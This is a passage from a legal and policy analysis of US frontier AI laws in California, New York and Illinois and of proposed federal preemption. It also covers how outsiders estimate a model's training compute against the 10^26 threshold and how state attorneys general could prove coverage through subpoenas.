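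The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, call for independent safety testing, emergency power to shut down dangerous models, and baseline safety standards for "all AI developers", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If the standards literally applied to all developers, the threshold for coverage would matter less, although it would still determine who had any duties that lawmakers reserved for the largest models. The recommendations respond to Newsom's order and do not replace the definitions report that the Department of Technology must submit to the legislature.

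Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1, followed on 7 December. It would rewrite SB 53, place independent evaluators inside frontier AI companies and lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The California Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, is a co-sponsor. If the bill passed in this form, a language model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, which is now well outside California's law, would be at four times the threshold.

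## New York's filing duty and the state of other US law

New York's RAISE Act uses California's definitions, under which the developer decides whether it is covered, but adds a filing duty. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with the state and has paid its share of the supervising office's costs. That office, since named the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is part of the Department of Financial Services. It hired its first full-time employee, a deputy director for the RAISE Act, in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026), and opened an online registration portal on 10 November.

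### The disclosure statement

Section 1428 of the General Business Law, in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires the statement to include the developer's name and any other names it trades under, the addresses of its headquarters and New York offices, and three contacts who can answer questions from the state. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years. A publicly traded developer lists only owners of 50% or more, so many will have no owners to list. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially.

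The list does not include the developer's models, training compute or revenue, so a company can file a complete statement without showing how it concluded that it is a large frontier developer. But DIGIT could ask for these details, because the statement must also contain "all the information required by the office".

The San Diego company from the previous section, with revenue of $610 million in 2026, becomes a large frontier developer on the day the New York law takes effect. If New Yorkers can use its model, it needs a statement on file that day. But the duty depends on activity in New York, so a company may file there later than it would notify the EU. Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains its first frontier model entirely in Texas, starting in March 2027, and releases it nationwide in September. It can wait until September to file in New York. If it also planned to sell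 the model in the EU, it would probably have had to notify the Commission before training began.

DIGIT must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed, without their contact details. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that, as of early December 2026, neither the law nor the state's announcement of the portal names any covered company. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that must register. This is very likely correct, but it is a journalist's inference, not an official determination.

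New York's list will name developers, whereas the list the AI Act requires the Commission to publish names models. New York's list will therefore not help settle whether a particular model from a registered company is above 10^26 operations. A company missing from the list may be outside the law or may have failed to file. Still, outsiders will be able to see which companies are missing, which they cannot do in California.

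The list may also be useful in California. The two states define a large frontier developer in the same words, so a company that registers in New York would struggle to convince California's Attorney General that it is not covered there. A company close to either threshold has to weigh this before registering as a precaution.

### The cost of filing and of not filing

Large frontier developers pay for DIGIT's work on the act in "pro rata shares", but the act does not specify what the shares are proportional to. If the work cost $6 million a year and eight companies split it equally, each would pay $750,000. If they split it by revenue and had $120 billion in revenue between them, a company with $600 million would pay $30,000. Either way, each company that fails to register raises the bill for the others, so registered companies have a reason to report a competitor they believe should have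 registered.

A company that fails to file when required faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus the assessments it owes. A company faces the same daily penalty if it fails to correct false information. A year's delay would cost the San Diego company $365,000, or 0.06% of its 2026 revenue, plus its unpaid share.

The Attorney General may be able to seek much more than the daily penalty for not filing a disclosure statement. Under the New York State Senate's text, the act's larger penalties apply if a large frontier developer fails to "publish or transmit" a required document. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the law firm Wiley Rein counts the disclosure statement among those documents. A developer could object that the act requires developers to file the statement, not transmit it, and sets a separate daily penalty for not filing. The state has the stronger argument,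 because the daily penalty applies "in addition to any other penalty or liability".

New York's higher maximum for later violations could greatly increase the total penalty. In California, the San Diego company risked at most $7 million for the seven documents it failed to produce in 2027. New York requires the same seven plus the disclosure statement. If a court treated each missing document as a violation, the maximum would be $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other seven, or $22 million. The company might argue that a violation is "subsequent" only if a court has already penalised an earlier one, which would reduce the maximum to $8 million.

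### A hearing that decides coverage

DIGIT can impose the daily penalty only "after notice and hearing". Suppose it sends a notice to a company with $900 million in revenue, and the company replies that its largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations. Only a large frontier developer has to file, so DIGIT can't impose the penalty without first finding that the company is one. DIGIT would therefore make an official decision on coverage before any lawsuit, and California has no equivalent process.

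The company could challenge the decision in state court. Under New York's usual rules for reviewing an agency decision made after a required hearing, the court would ask whether substantial evidence supported DIGIT's factual findings and would not recount the operations itself. If the decision stood, the Attorney General might argue in a later penalty suit that the company could not dispute its status again.

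This is still much weaker than the Commission's power to designate a model, because DIGIT has to find that the company crossed both thresholds. The act also gives DIGIT no express power to demand records from a company that has not filed. An officer who conducts an agency hearing in New York can ordinarily issue subpoenas, but DIGIT would need some reason to suspect the company before holding a hearing.

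Tips could lead DIGIT to suspect that an unregistered company is covered, since the public can report critical safety incidents involving the company's model. Employees may be more hesitant to come forward than in California, because the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. They would have to rely on New York's general whistleblower law.

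The penalty clause also uses an undefined term. It applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" in New York without a current statement, but the act defines only "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". A company might argue that the clause therefore has no clear meaning. A court would probably treat the term as a drafting error, since the clause refers to disclosures "required by this section", and the section requires them only from large frontier developers.

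### How far the rulemaking power reaches

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority as broad. It says the department has led in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may try to do the same in AI. The New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) sets out the rulemaking power in two sentences. The first lets DIGIT adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed", and the second lets it consider further reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency.

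DIGIT could argue that the definitions are provisions of the article like any others and that it cannot implement them without deciding what they mean. For example, it cannot run a register of companies above $500 million in "gross revenues" unless it knows whether to include the share of sales that a cloud company keeps. On this argument, it could also define control, which determines who counts as an affiliate, and decide how to count training compute.

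Changing the thresholds would be much harder to defend. The legislature wrote 10^26 operations and $500 million into the statute, and New York courts do not let an agency contradict the law it implements or make basic policy choices that belong to the legislature. The act also lets DIGIT recommend updates to the law in the annual reports it must produce from January 2028, which would make little sense if DIGIT could rewrite the definitions itself.

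A rule allowing DIGIT to designate companies or models would face similar objections. The act uses the word "designating" only for federal laws, regulations and guidance on incident reporting that DIGIT accepts as equivalent to New York's own. A developer would argue that the legislature could have extended this power to companies or models and chose not to. It could add that the published list covers companies that "have filed disclosure statements", so the list could not include a company that DIGIT added on its own initiative. DIGIT's best reply would be that it must identify covered companies anyway before it can penalise them, but the act provides for that through a hearing on the evidence, which does not support a general power to designate.

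DIGIT might instead require any company that trains a model with more than 5 × 10^25 operations to submit its calculation, which would give the state some of the early warning that the Commission gets from notifications. But under section 1425, the article "shall only apply to frontier models", so a company with no model above 10^26 could reasonably say that DIGIT has no authority over it. DIGIT would have a stronger case for requiring companies that already accept coverage to report the compute used for each of their models, including those they consider too small. It could describe this as additional information for safety and transparency, and it would learn which models a registered company had left outside its framework.

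A developer that had to include its compute in a disclosure statement might not be able to keep that figure confidential. The act exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from the state's public records law, but not disclosure statements, so the developer would need to rely on the general exemption for trade secrets.

As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have proposed any rule under the act. New York normally requires 60 days of public comment on a proposed rule, so unless the department uses its emergency procedure, the first companies will have no official guidance on counting when they decide whether to register. Only the legislature could change the definitions. Governor Hochul has said that AI regulation will be a key topic of her next State of the State address (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*), and she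 has raised the possibility of requiring safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

### From compute spending to revenue

The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 used spending to decide which developers were large. The law firm Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes it as combining a high technical benchmark with spending thresholds for each model and for a developer's total training. A frontier model had to take more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million in compute, and a large developer had to have spent more than $100 million training such models.

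These tests never took effect. Hochul and legislative leaders had already agreed to replace them when she signed the bill in December 2025, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The amendment she signed in March 2026 kept the 10^26 threshold, dropped the spending tests and used revenue to identify large developers. It also reduced both maximum penalties by 90%. The maximum for a first violation had been $10 million and is now $1 million, and the maximum for later ones fell from $30 million to $3 million.

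Revenue is much easier to prove than spending on compute, because the same training run can cost very different amounts. A company that runs H100 chips at 40% utilisation needs about 70 million chip-hours to reach 10^26 operations. That costs $140 million at $2 an hour but $98 million at $1.40, which would have put the model outside the original law. A company that owned its chips would have had no rental bill, so someone would have had to choose a price for the chip-hours. As computing became cheaper, the spending test would also have excluded larger and larger models.

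Companies, by contrast, already record their revenue for other reasons. Publicly traded companies publish audited accounts, and private ones have tax returns and usually financial statements for their investors. A state may still have to argue about affiliates or sales through a cloud company, but it no longer has to work out what a training run cost. The amendment simplified only the test for whether a developer is large, so the state must still prove that the run exceeded 10^26 operations.

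The amendment also changed which companies have the full duties. Suppose a start-up raises $3 billion from investors, spends $400 million training a frontier model and has no products yet. It would have been a large developer under the original law, but under the amended law it has only the basic duties and faces no penalties, because investment is not revenue. This is a poor result if the law is meant to supervise whoever builds the most powerful models, although the company would probably cross the revenue threshold if it began selling a successful model.

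The amendment also removed a rule on distillation. In the original text, a model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million, even if it used far fewer than 10^26 operations. The state would have had to prove which model it was distilled from, but not that it exceeded the 10^26 threshold. Under the amended text, a distilled model counts as a frontier model only if its compute exceeds 10^26 operations, which brings back the dispute over whether that count includes the compute used to train the teacher model.

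### Illinois

Illinois is the third state with a frontier AI law. Its law, SB 315, takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch. The American Enterprise Institute groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Laws of this type place duties directly on developers and leave them to work out whether they are covered, so developers probably make the first determination under the Illinois law too.

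### Federal action so far

As of early December 2026, no federal law, executive action or court ruling appears to have displaced the state laws. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 called for a minimally burdensome national policy on AI and directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* warned that the act might face federal opposition because of the order. The order could not itself repeal state laws, since only Congress can override a valid state law and only a court can hold one invalid.

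On 17 November, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to pursue violations of the state's RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit had a designated leader and was still hiring.

Congress has considered several proposals to replace state rules with national ones. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted (overridden) state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law.

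On 23 July, the same two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the bill uses the states' threshold of 10^26 operations but lets the government adjust it by rule. An under secretary of commerce would write rules on the minimum contents of safety frameworks and review incident reports. State attorneys general could opt in to receive those reports.

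The power to adjust the threshold resembles the Commission's power to amend the figure of 10^25 and goes further than anything in the California or New York statutes. The government could lower the threshold for everyone to 5 × 10^25, but nothing in Restrepo's account would let it designate an individual model below the threshold as covered. Developers would presumably still apply the definition to themselves first.

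The FRONTIER Act would, however, require the very largest developers to hire licensed independent organisations to assess their governance and safeguards. An assessor with access to training records could notice that a company had undercounted a model's compute and so left it out of its framework. This would not help with a company that denied being covered at all, because it would not hire an assessor.

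A Senate draft from September comes closer to designation. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). To block a model, an official would have to make a decision about that particular model, which no state official can do under present laws. But the official would be deciding whether the model was safe enough to release, and might have no power to extend the law to models it didn't already cover. If the law applied only above a fixed compute threshold, a developer facing a block could still argue that its model was below the threshold.

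## Estimating a model's training compute from outside

None of the three laws requires a developer to publish how much compute it used to train a model, so outsiders have to estimate it. The main public source of estimates is Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute whose database covers more than 3,700 models. Its estimates can often show that a model is far above or below a threshold, but they rarely show which side a model close to the threshold falls on.

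### Parameters, chips and cost

Epoch AI records a developer's own figure for training compute if there is one, and otherwise prefers to estimate it from the model's parameters and training tokens (*Estimation*). Meta disclosed that Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Joint Research Centre, compares two estimates for this model. The architecture formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a more detailed calculation that allows for the extra work of processing long texts gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP.

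When those details are missing, Epoch estimates compute from the hardware used. OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained GPT-4, but it reportedly used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second, so 25,000 of them running at full speed for 95 days would perform 6.4 × 10^25 operations. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25, about 33% of that maximum. Even at 20%, the total would be 1.3 × 10^25, so if the reports are right, GPT-4 was above the EU threshold.

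Epoch prefers the architecture method because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulators because developers tend to consider their architecture and dataset size more sensitive than their chip use, and because cloud companies could help check the figures. An outsider often has to use whichever method the leaked or published details allow.

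Sometimes a model's training cost is the only available evidence of its compute. Epoch used the known training cost of Mistral Large, a French model, and a cloud company's rates for chips to estimate that it was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU threshold of 10^25. If Mistral had paid 15% more per chip-hour than Epoch assumed, the same budget would have bought less than 10^25 FLOP.

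### When utilisation decides coverage

Suppose a journalist learns that a company trained a model on 35,000 H100 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. At 40% utilisation, the total is

35,000 × 7,776,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 = 1.08 × 10^26 operations.

At 35% utilisation, the estimate is 0.94 × 10^26. The model is above the threshold in California and New York in the first case and below it in the second, and the estimate crosses the threshold at about 37%. Epoch considers 30–50% typical for large training runs, while Erben and colleagues give a range of 20–60%. The company knows its utilisation from its logs, but the journalist probably doesn't know it.

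Other small errors could change the answer. At 40% utilisation, the run passes 10^26 operations on day 84, so leaving out a week of training would lead the journalist to the wrong conclusion. The number format matters even more. If the company trained with 8-bit numbers, the chips' peak speed would be about twice as high, and 35% utilisation would give 1.9 × 10^26 operations.

Outsiders can sometimes work out how many chips a data centre contains from satellite images and building permits, which Epoch AI uses to track large sites. But a data centre's capacity is becoming less useful for estimating the compute of any particular training run. According to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), one Microsoft site in Atlanta could already do 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month. By November 2026 the largest known data centre had the capacity of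 1.5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At 40% utilisation, it could perform 10^26 operations in about two days.

Companies also use much of their capacity for other work. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs for released models accounted for roughly 10% of total research spending on compute at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. An outsider who assumed that a company's whole research budget had gone into one model would overestimate that model's compute several times over.

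Outside estimators can also count too few chips. According to Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's chief system architect has said that the company trained GPT-4.5 across more than one cluster because no single cluster was large enough. Someone who knew about only one of those clusters would have underestimated the number of chips.

### Inferring compute from test scores

For many closed models, outsiders have neither the architecture nor the hardware details, so Epoch estimates compute from benchmark scores. It uses models whose compute is known to fit an S-shaped curve relating scores on a benchmark to compute, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the closed model's score. If similar models score 60% at 10^25 FLOP and 70% at 4 × 10^25, a model that scores 65% probably used about 2 × 10^25. Epoch repeats this for every available benchmark and takes the median estimate.

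Newer training methods get higher scores from the same compute, so old models make poor comparisons. When Epoch applied the method to leading models from 2024, it compared them only with models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

Epoch AI tested the method on models whose training compute it knew, by hiding each model's figure, estimating it from the other models, and comparing the two. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate was 4.6 times too high for DeepSeek-V2 and about a third too low for Llama 3.1 405B. The most problematic error for a regulator was on Qwen2.5 72B, a Chinese model trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, wrongly placing it above the EU threshold.

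No larger study appears to compare outside estimates with figures that developers disclosed later. Epoch's test is a reasonable substitute, but it could only include models whose developers had published enough detail, and these may differ from the models of more secretive developers. The largest model in the test used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so it offers no direct evidence about errors near 10^26 FLOP.

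Erben and colleagues report that earlier research found the other two methods, estimating from hardware and from architecture, typically agree, with results differing by at most a factor of two even when researchers have to guess some of the inputs. This agreement is reassuring but limited evidence of accuracy, because both estimates could still be wrong.

### How much confidence to place in an estimate

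Epoch gives each entry in its database one of three confidence labels. Each label corresponds to a range that Epoch expects to contain the true value 90% of the time. The ranges are wide enough that many estimates cannot place a model on either side of 10^26:

| Label | True value expected within a factor of | Model is probably below 10^26 if the estimate is under | Model is probably above 10^26 if the estimate is over |
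|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Likely | 10 | 10^25 | 10^27 |
| Speculative | about 31 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^27 |

The label reflects the least certain of an entry's compute, parameters and data set size, so a compute estimate may be more certain than its label suggests. Even so, the narrowest range is far wider than the 30% margin that the European Commission allows providers. Epoch would give an estimate its best label, "Confident", if utilisation were the only assumption. The journalist's estimate for the 35,000 chips would therefore be labelled "Confident", but it would not be precise enough to show whether the model was covered.

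Some estimates also depend on other estimates. Inflection, an American start-up, said it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of the compute of GPT-4. Using Epoch's figure for GPT-4, that comes to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. Epoch instead recorded 1.0 × 10^25, the figure Inflection had reported for the model's weaker predecessor, reasoning that the newer model must have used at least as much compute. That is a sensible guess, but the predecessor could have been trained less efficiently. Deciding whether the AI Act's presumption applied would require Inflection's own records.

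### How many models exceed the thresholds

Epoch AI's latest count lists 33 publicly known models that Epoch believes were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Another 22 are probably below that threshold, but Epoch can't confidently rule them out. The list stops in mid-2025, and Epoch does not appear to have replaced it. The recent items on its *Data Insights* page, which run to December 2026, cover subjects such as chip sales and Anthropic's spending on compute but do not include a new count.

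Only nine of the 33 estimates have Epoch's "high-precision" label. For eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch gives no figure but infers from their performance and their developers' resources that they passed 10^25.

Two models on the list, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), have estimates above 10^26. A separate summary by Epoch AI adds xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, and describes it as the largest known training run. Three is a minimum, because some of the models without a figure could also be above 10^26 and the count leaves out almost everything released since mid-2025.

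Forecasters expected the number of models above compute thresholds to grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026 and 30 by the start of 2027, with alternative scenarios of 10 and 80 for the later date. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts for the end of 2028 of 165 models above 10^25 (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). The earlier projection is still hard to check. If outsiders can name only three models, there may be fewer large training runs than Epoch expected, or developers may have stopped publishing enough information to identify them.

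Epoch also generally records fine-tuning compute separately from the main training figure, whereas all three laws add the two together. A model that meets California's definition of a frontier model could therefore appear in Epoch's database with a figure below 10^26. The database leaves out unannounced models, including any still in training.

### Models whose position was uncertain

After the writer Ethan Mollick discussed Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a piece in early 2025, Anthropic told him that the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note reproduced by Willison (2025). The cost supports the claim. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $30 million pays for about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, far short of 10^26. Epoch's estimate of 3.4 × 10^25, with a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26, is not fully independent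 of the developer because it draws on Anthropic's comments.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 were harder to place. Epoch puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP with low precision, and the model would be above 10^26 if the true figure were 1.6 times as high. GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

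Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that the trend did not hold. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for the later stages. New reinforcement learning methods then made the later stages much more productive, so a developer could match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. Applying those methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments, data and time than OpenAI had while competitors were gaining on it. Epoch concludes that OpenAI very likely applied them to a smaller model and used less compute in total than it had for GPT-4.5.

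This argument ranks the two models but doesn't give a figure for GPT-5. If GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, then GPT-5 used less than 10^26, but if GPT-4.5 used 1.5 × 10^26, GPT-5 could have been above or below 10^26. Epoch also counted only the final training run and acknowledged that compute used by a larger model to generate training data might belong in the total.

Claude Opus 4 is the clearest example of a model that outsiders cannot classify. Epoch's estimate of its training compute, 1.5 × 10^26, is speculative. Epoch gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, and the state threshold falls in the middle of that range.

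Grok 4 is easier to classify, even though its estimate is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours, based largely on company statements that it calls "often vague". Running at full speed with 16-bit numbers, the chips would perform 8.8 × 10^26 operations in that time. Epoch's figure of about 5 × 10^26 implies an average utilisation of 57%, which seems high, but the total would fall below the 10^26 threshold only if utilisation were under about 11%. Unless the number of hours is badly wrong, Grok 4 was above the threshold.

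Epoch does not appear to have published compute estimates for the leading models of 2026, including GPT-6, which it had expected before release to use more compute than GPT-4.5. Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued after Grok 4, the largest runs would now use around 5 × 10^27 operations, or 50 times the state threshold. Coverage would then be uncertain mostly for smaller models and for companies somewhat behind the frontier. GPT-5 is a reason not to rely too heavily on this trend for any particular model.

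### Why estimates have become harder

Developers have become less open about how they train their models. Erben and colleagues found that only DeepSeek, among the companies that had released reasoning models, had shared details of its training methods or use of compute. Even in 2023, Epoch had training compute figures for only 44 of that year's 70 notable models.

To estimate a mixture-of-experts model's training compute, an outsider needs the number of parameters it uses per token, which can't be worked out from the total alone. Anyone can find this number for an open-weight model by examining it. But a closed model with a leaked total of two trillion parameters could use 50 billion or 200 billion per token, and the compute estimate would differ by a factor of four.

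Reinforcement learning complicates every method because the model spends much of this stage generating answers, which uses chips far less efficiently than pre-training does. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, but only 5–20% for reinforcement learning. Their appendix uses an even lower range for reinforcement learning, 1–10%, which suggests that outsiders know little about the actual utilisation.

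Suppose the company with 35,000 H100 chips achieved 35% utilisation in pre-training, performing 0.94 × 10^26 operations, and then used the same chips for 30 days of reinforcement learning. At 5% utilisation, the reinforcement learning adds 0.04 × 10^26 operations and the model stays just below the state threshold. At 20%, it adds 0.18 × 10^26 and the model exceeds the threshold. An outsider who knew the number of chips, the dates and the pre-training utilisation still could not tell whether the model was covered without knowing the utilisation during reinforcement learning.

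Reinforcement learning used to take so little compute that estimates could ignore it. But Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI said it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between benchmark scores and compute. Epoch does not use benchmark scores to estimate the compute of reasoning models, which include most of the leading models since late 2024.

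Synthetic data can distort an estimate in either direction. A model trained on a stronger model's answers may score better than its own training compute would suggest, so an estimate based on its scores will be too high. Denain and Wu note that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. An estimate based on parameters and tokens leaves out the compute a developer used to generate its own data, so it will be too low wherever the law counts that compute. The EU also counts the compute used to generate private samples that were later discarded. Those samples leave no trace in the finished model, so an outsider has almost no way to estimate how many there were.

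## How a state attorney general could prove that the threshold was crossed

An outside estimate may give an attorney general reason to suspect that a developer crossed the threshold, but a court will want better evidence, most of which is in the developer's own files.

Suppose a company in Seattle releases a language model to customers in California and New York in March 2027. Its revenue in 2026 was $900 million. It publishes neither a framework nor a transparency report, and it tells a journalist that training took 9.6 × 10^25 operations. An outside researcher estimates that it took 1.2 × 10^26. If the researcher is right, the company is a large frontier developer in both states and has broken both laws.

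### The elements and the burden of proof

To win a penalty, the attorney general has to prove that:

- the model is a foundation model
- training it took more than 10^26 operations
- the company is the one that trained it
- the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year
- the company failed to do something the law required of it at the time

New York's attorney general must also show that the model is connected to New York, and cannot use the act against the state's accredited universities over their academic research.

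Two of these should be easy to prove in the Seattle case. The company's website probably advertises a general assistant that can write, translate and program, and a court can use a company's own statements against it. Audited accounts would normally prove the revenue.

It can be harder to prove who trained a model. Both laws add up affiliates' revenue, but neither expressly adds up their compute. If two companies each perform 6 × 10^25 operations on a joint model, the model is above 10^26, but each company can say that its own share is below the threshold. New York could answer that the two companies count as one person, because the New York State Senate's text defines a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert". AGORA's copy of SB 53 has no such definition, so California would have to argue that each partner used the whole amount.

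The state also has to show when the model crossed the threshold. If the Seattle model's training compute was 9.7 × 10^25 operations at its release in March and passed 10^26 only after more reinforcement learning in June, the company did not have to publish a transparency report in March. The state would have to build its case on the June version.

Neither act names a standard of proof for penalties, so the ordinary civil standard almost certainly applies. Under that standard, the state must show that each element is more likely true than not (a "preponderance of the evidence"). SB 53 shifts the burden to the developer in one case, when an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A developer could cite this provision to argue that the legislature would have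 shifted the burden for coverage too if it had intended to.

In theory, even a rough estimate could meet the civil standard of proof. Suppose the researcher's errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a 90% chance that the true figure is within a factor of three of 1.2 × 10^26. The chance that the true figure is above 10^26 is then about 61%. But a judge is unlikely to penalise a company on that estimate alone when logs could settle the matter. Under California's Evidence Code, courts should distrust weak evidence from a party that could have produced something stronger, and a state that had never asked for the logs would be open to that criticism.

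If a provider never notifies the European Commission, the Commission, like a state attorney general, has to establish how much compute was used before it can rely on the presumption of high-impact capabilities. The main difference is that EU law requires the provider to report the figure, while a state has to obtain it and then persuade a judge that the threshold was crossed.

### California's investigative subpoenas

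SB 53 itself gives the Attorney General no investigative powers. But the Attorney General heads California's Department of Justice, and the head of any state department may investigate matters within the department's jurisdiction, according to Justia's *2007 California Government Code Article 2. Investigations And Hearings* (2007). The current section 11181, in Counsel Stack's *California § 11181* (2026), authorises subpoenas for documents and testimony, and written questions (interrogatories). A company subpoenaed for testimony must send the people most qualified to answer, so the Attorney General could ask the Seattle company for whoever best knows how it counted its compute.

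The state needs very little suspicion to investigate. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate on mere suspicion, "or even just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. The agency must have authority to make the inquiry, its demand must not be too indefinite, and the information it seeks must be reasonably relevant. A corporation cannot refuse the demand by invoking the privilege against self-incrimination.

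The company might object that the state has no authority over it under SB 53 until the state shows that it is covered. The California Court of Appeal considered a similar argument in *State Water Resources Control Board v. Baldwin & Sons, Inc* (2020), where a water regulator wanted financial records from several firms to find out which of them were responsible for pollution at a building site. Quoting an earlier case, the court accepted that an agency may subpoena records to learn whether a company falls under its jurisdiction. An attorney general would need records for the same purpose in a coverage dispute.

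A company that objects to a subpoena must state its objection and wait for the department to bring a proceeding to compel compliance. Under Public.Law's *Government Code section 11187*, only that proceeding can decide whether the objection is valid. The court orders the company to explain its refusal and, if the department issued the subpoena properly, to comply, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 11188* (2026). Refusing to obey the order to comply is contempt. Technical mistakes by the state can still delay enforcement. In *Brovelli*, the court annulled contempt findings because officials had handed the papers to a sales manager and an office manager without a required notice.

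Because the Seattle company does business in California, the state can require it to deliver documents to a county where the Attorney General has an office. If a developer did no business in California, the state would have to use the slower procedures for out-of-state witnesses.

Delay is probably the company's best form of resistance. The firms in *Baldwin* negotiated for seven months without agreement, and after they lost, the trial court suspended its order while they appealed. But in the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Walmart Inc* (2020), the courts refused to suspend the order, so Walmart had to answer questions about hazardous waste before its appeal was over. The opinion is unpublished and so has no value as precedent, but it repeats an earlier court's remark that constitutional challenges to such demands are "seldom successful".

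### New York's powers

The RAISE Act does not expressly give the attorney general subpoena power either. That power usually comes from section 63(12) of the Executive Law, in Justia's *NY Exec L § 63* (2025), which covers repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. It lets the attorney general "take proof", determine the facts and issue subpoenas. Persistent illegality includes continuing an illegal act, so a company that operates for months without a required framework probably qualifies, though a single late incident report might not. Section 63(12) also lets a court order the company to stop breaking the law, while the RAISE Act's own penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties.

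A second route is section 63(8), which lets the attorney general inquire into matters of public safety with the governor's approval. Anyone who disobeys a subpoena in such an inquiry without reasonable cause commits a misdemeanour. An attorney general would more likely use this power after a serious incident than to check a company's calculations.

New York requires slightly more suspicion than California to support a subpoena. In *Airbnb, Inc. v Schneiderman* (2014), the New York Supreme Court, a trial court, considered a subpoena for data on everyone who rented out a home in the state through Airbnb. The attorney general needed some factual basis, though less than probable cause, and supplied it with searches of Airbnb's website, tax registration figures and an article quoting a co-founder on hosts' earnings. An outside compute estimate, together with the Seattle company's statement to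 the journalist, would probably meet that standard.

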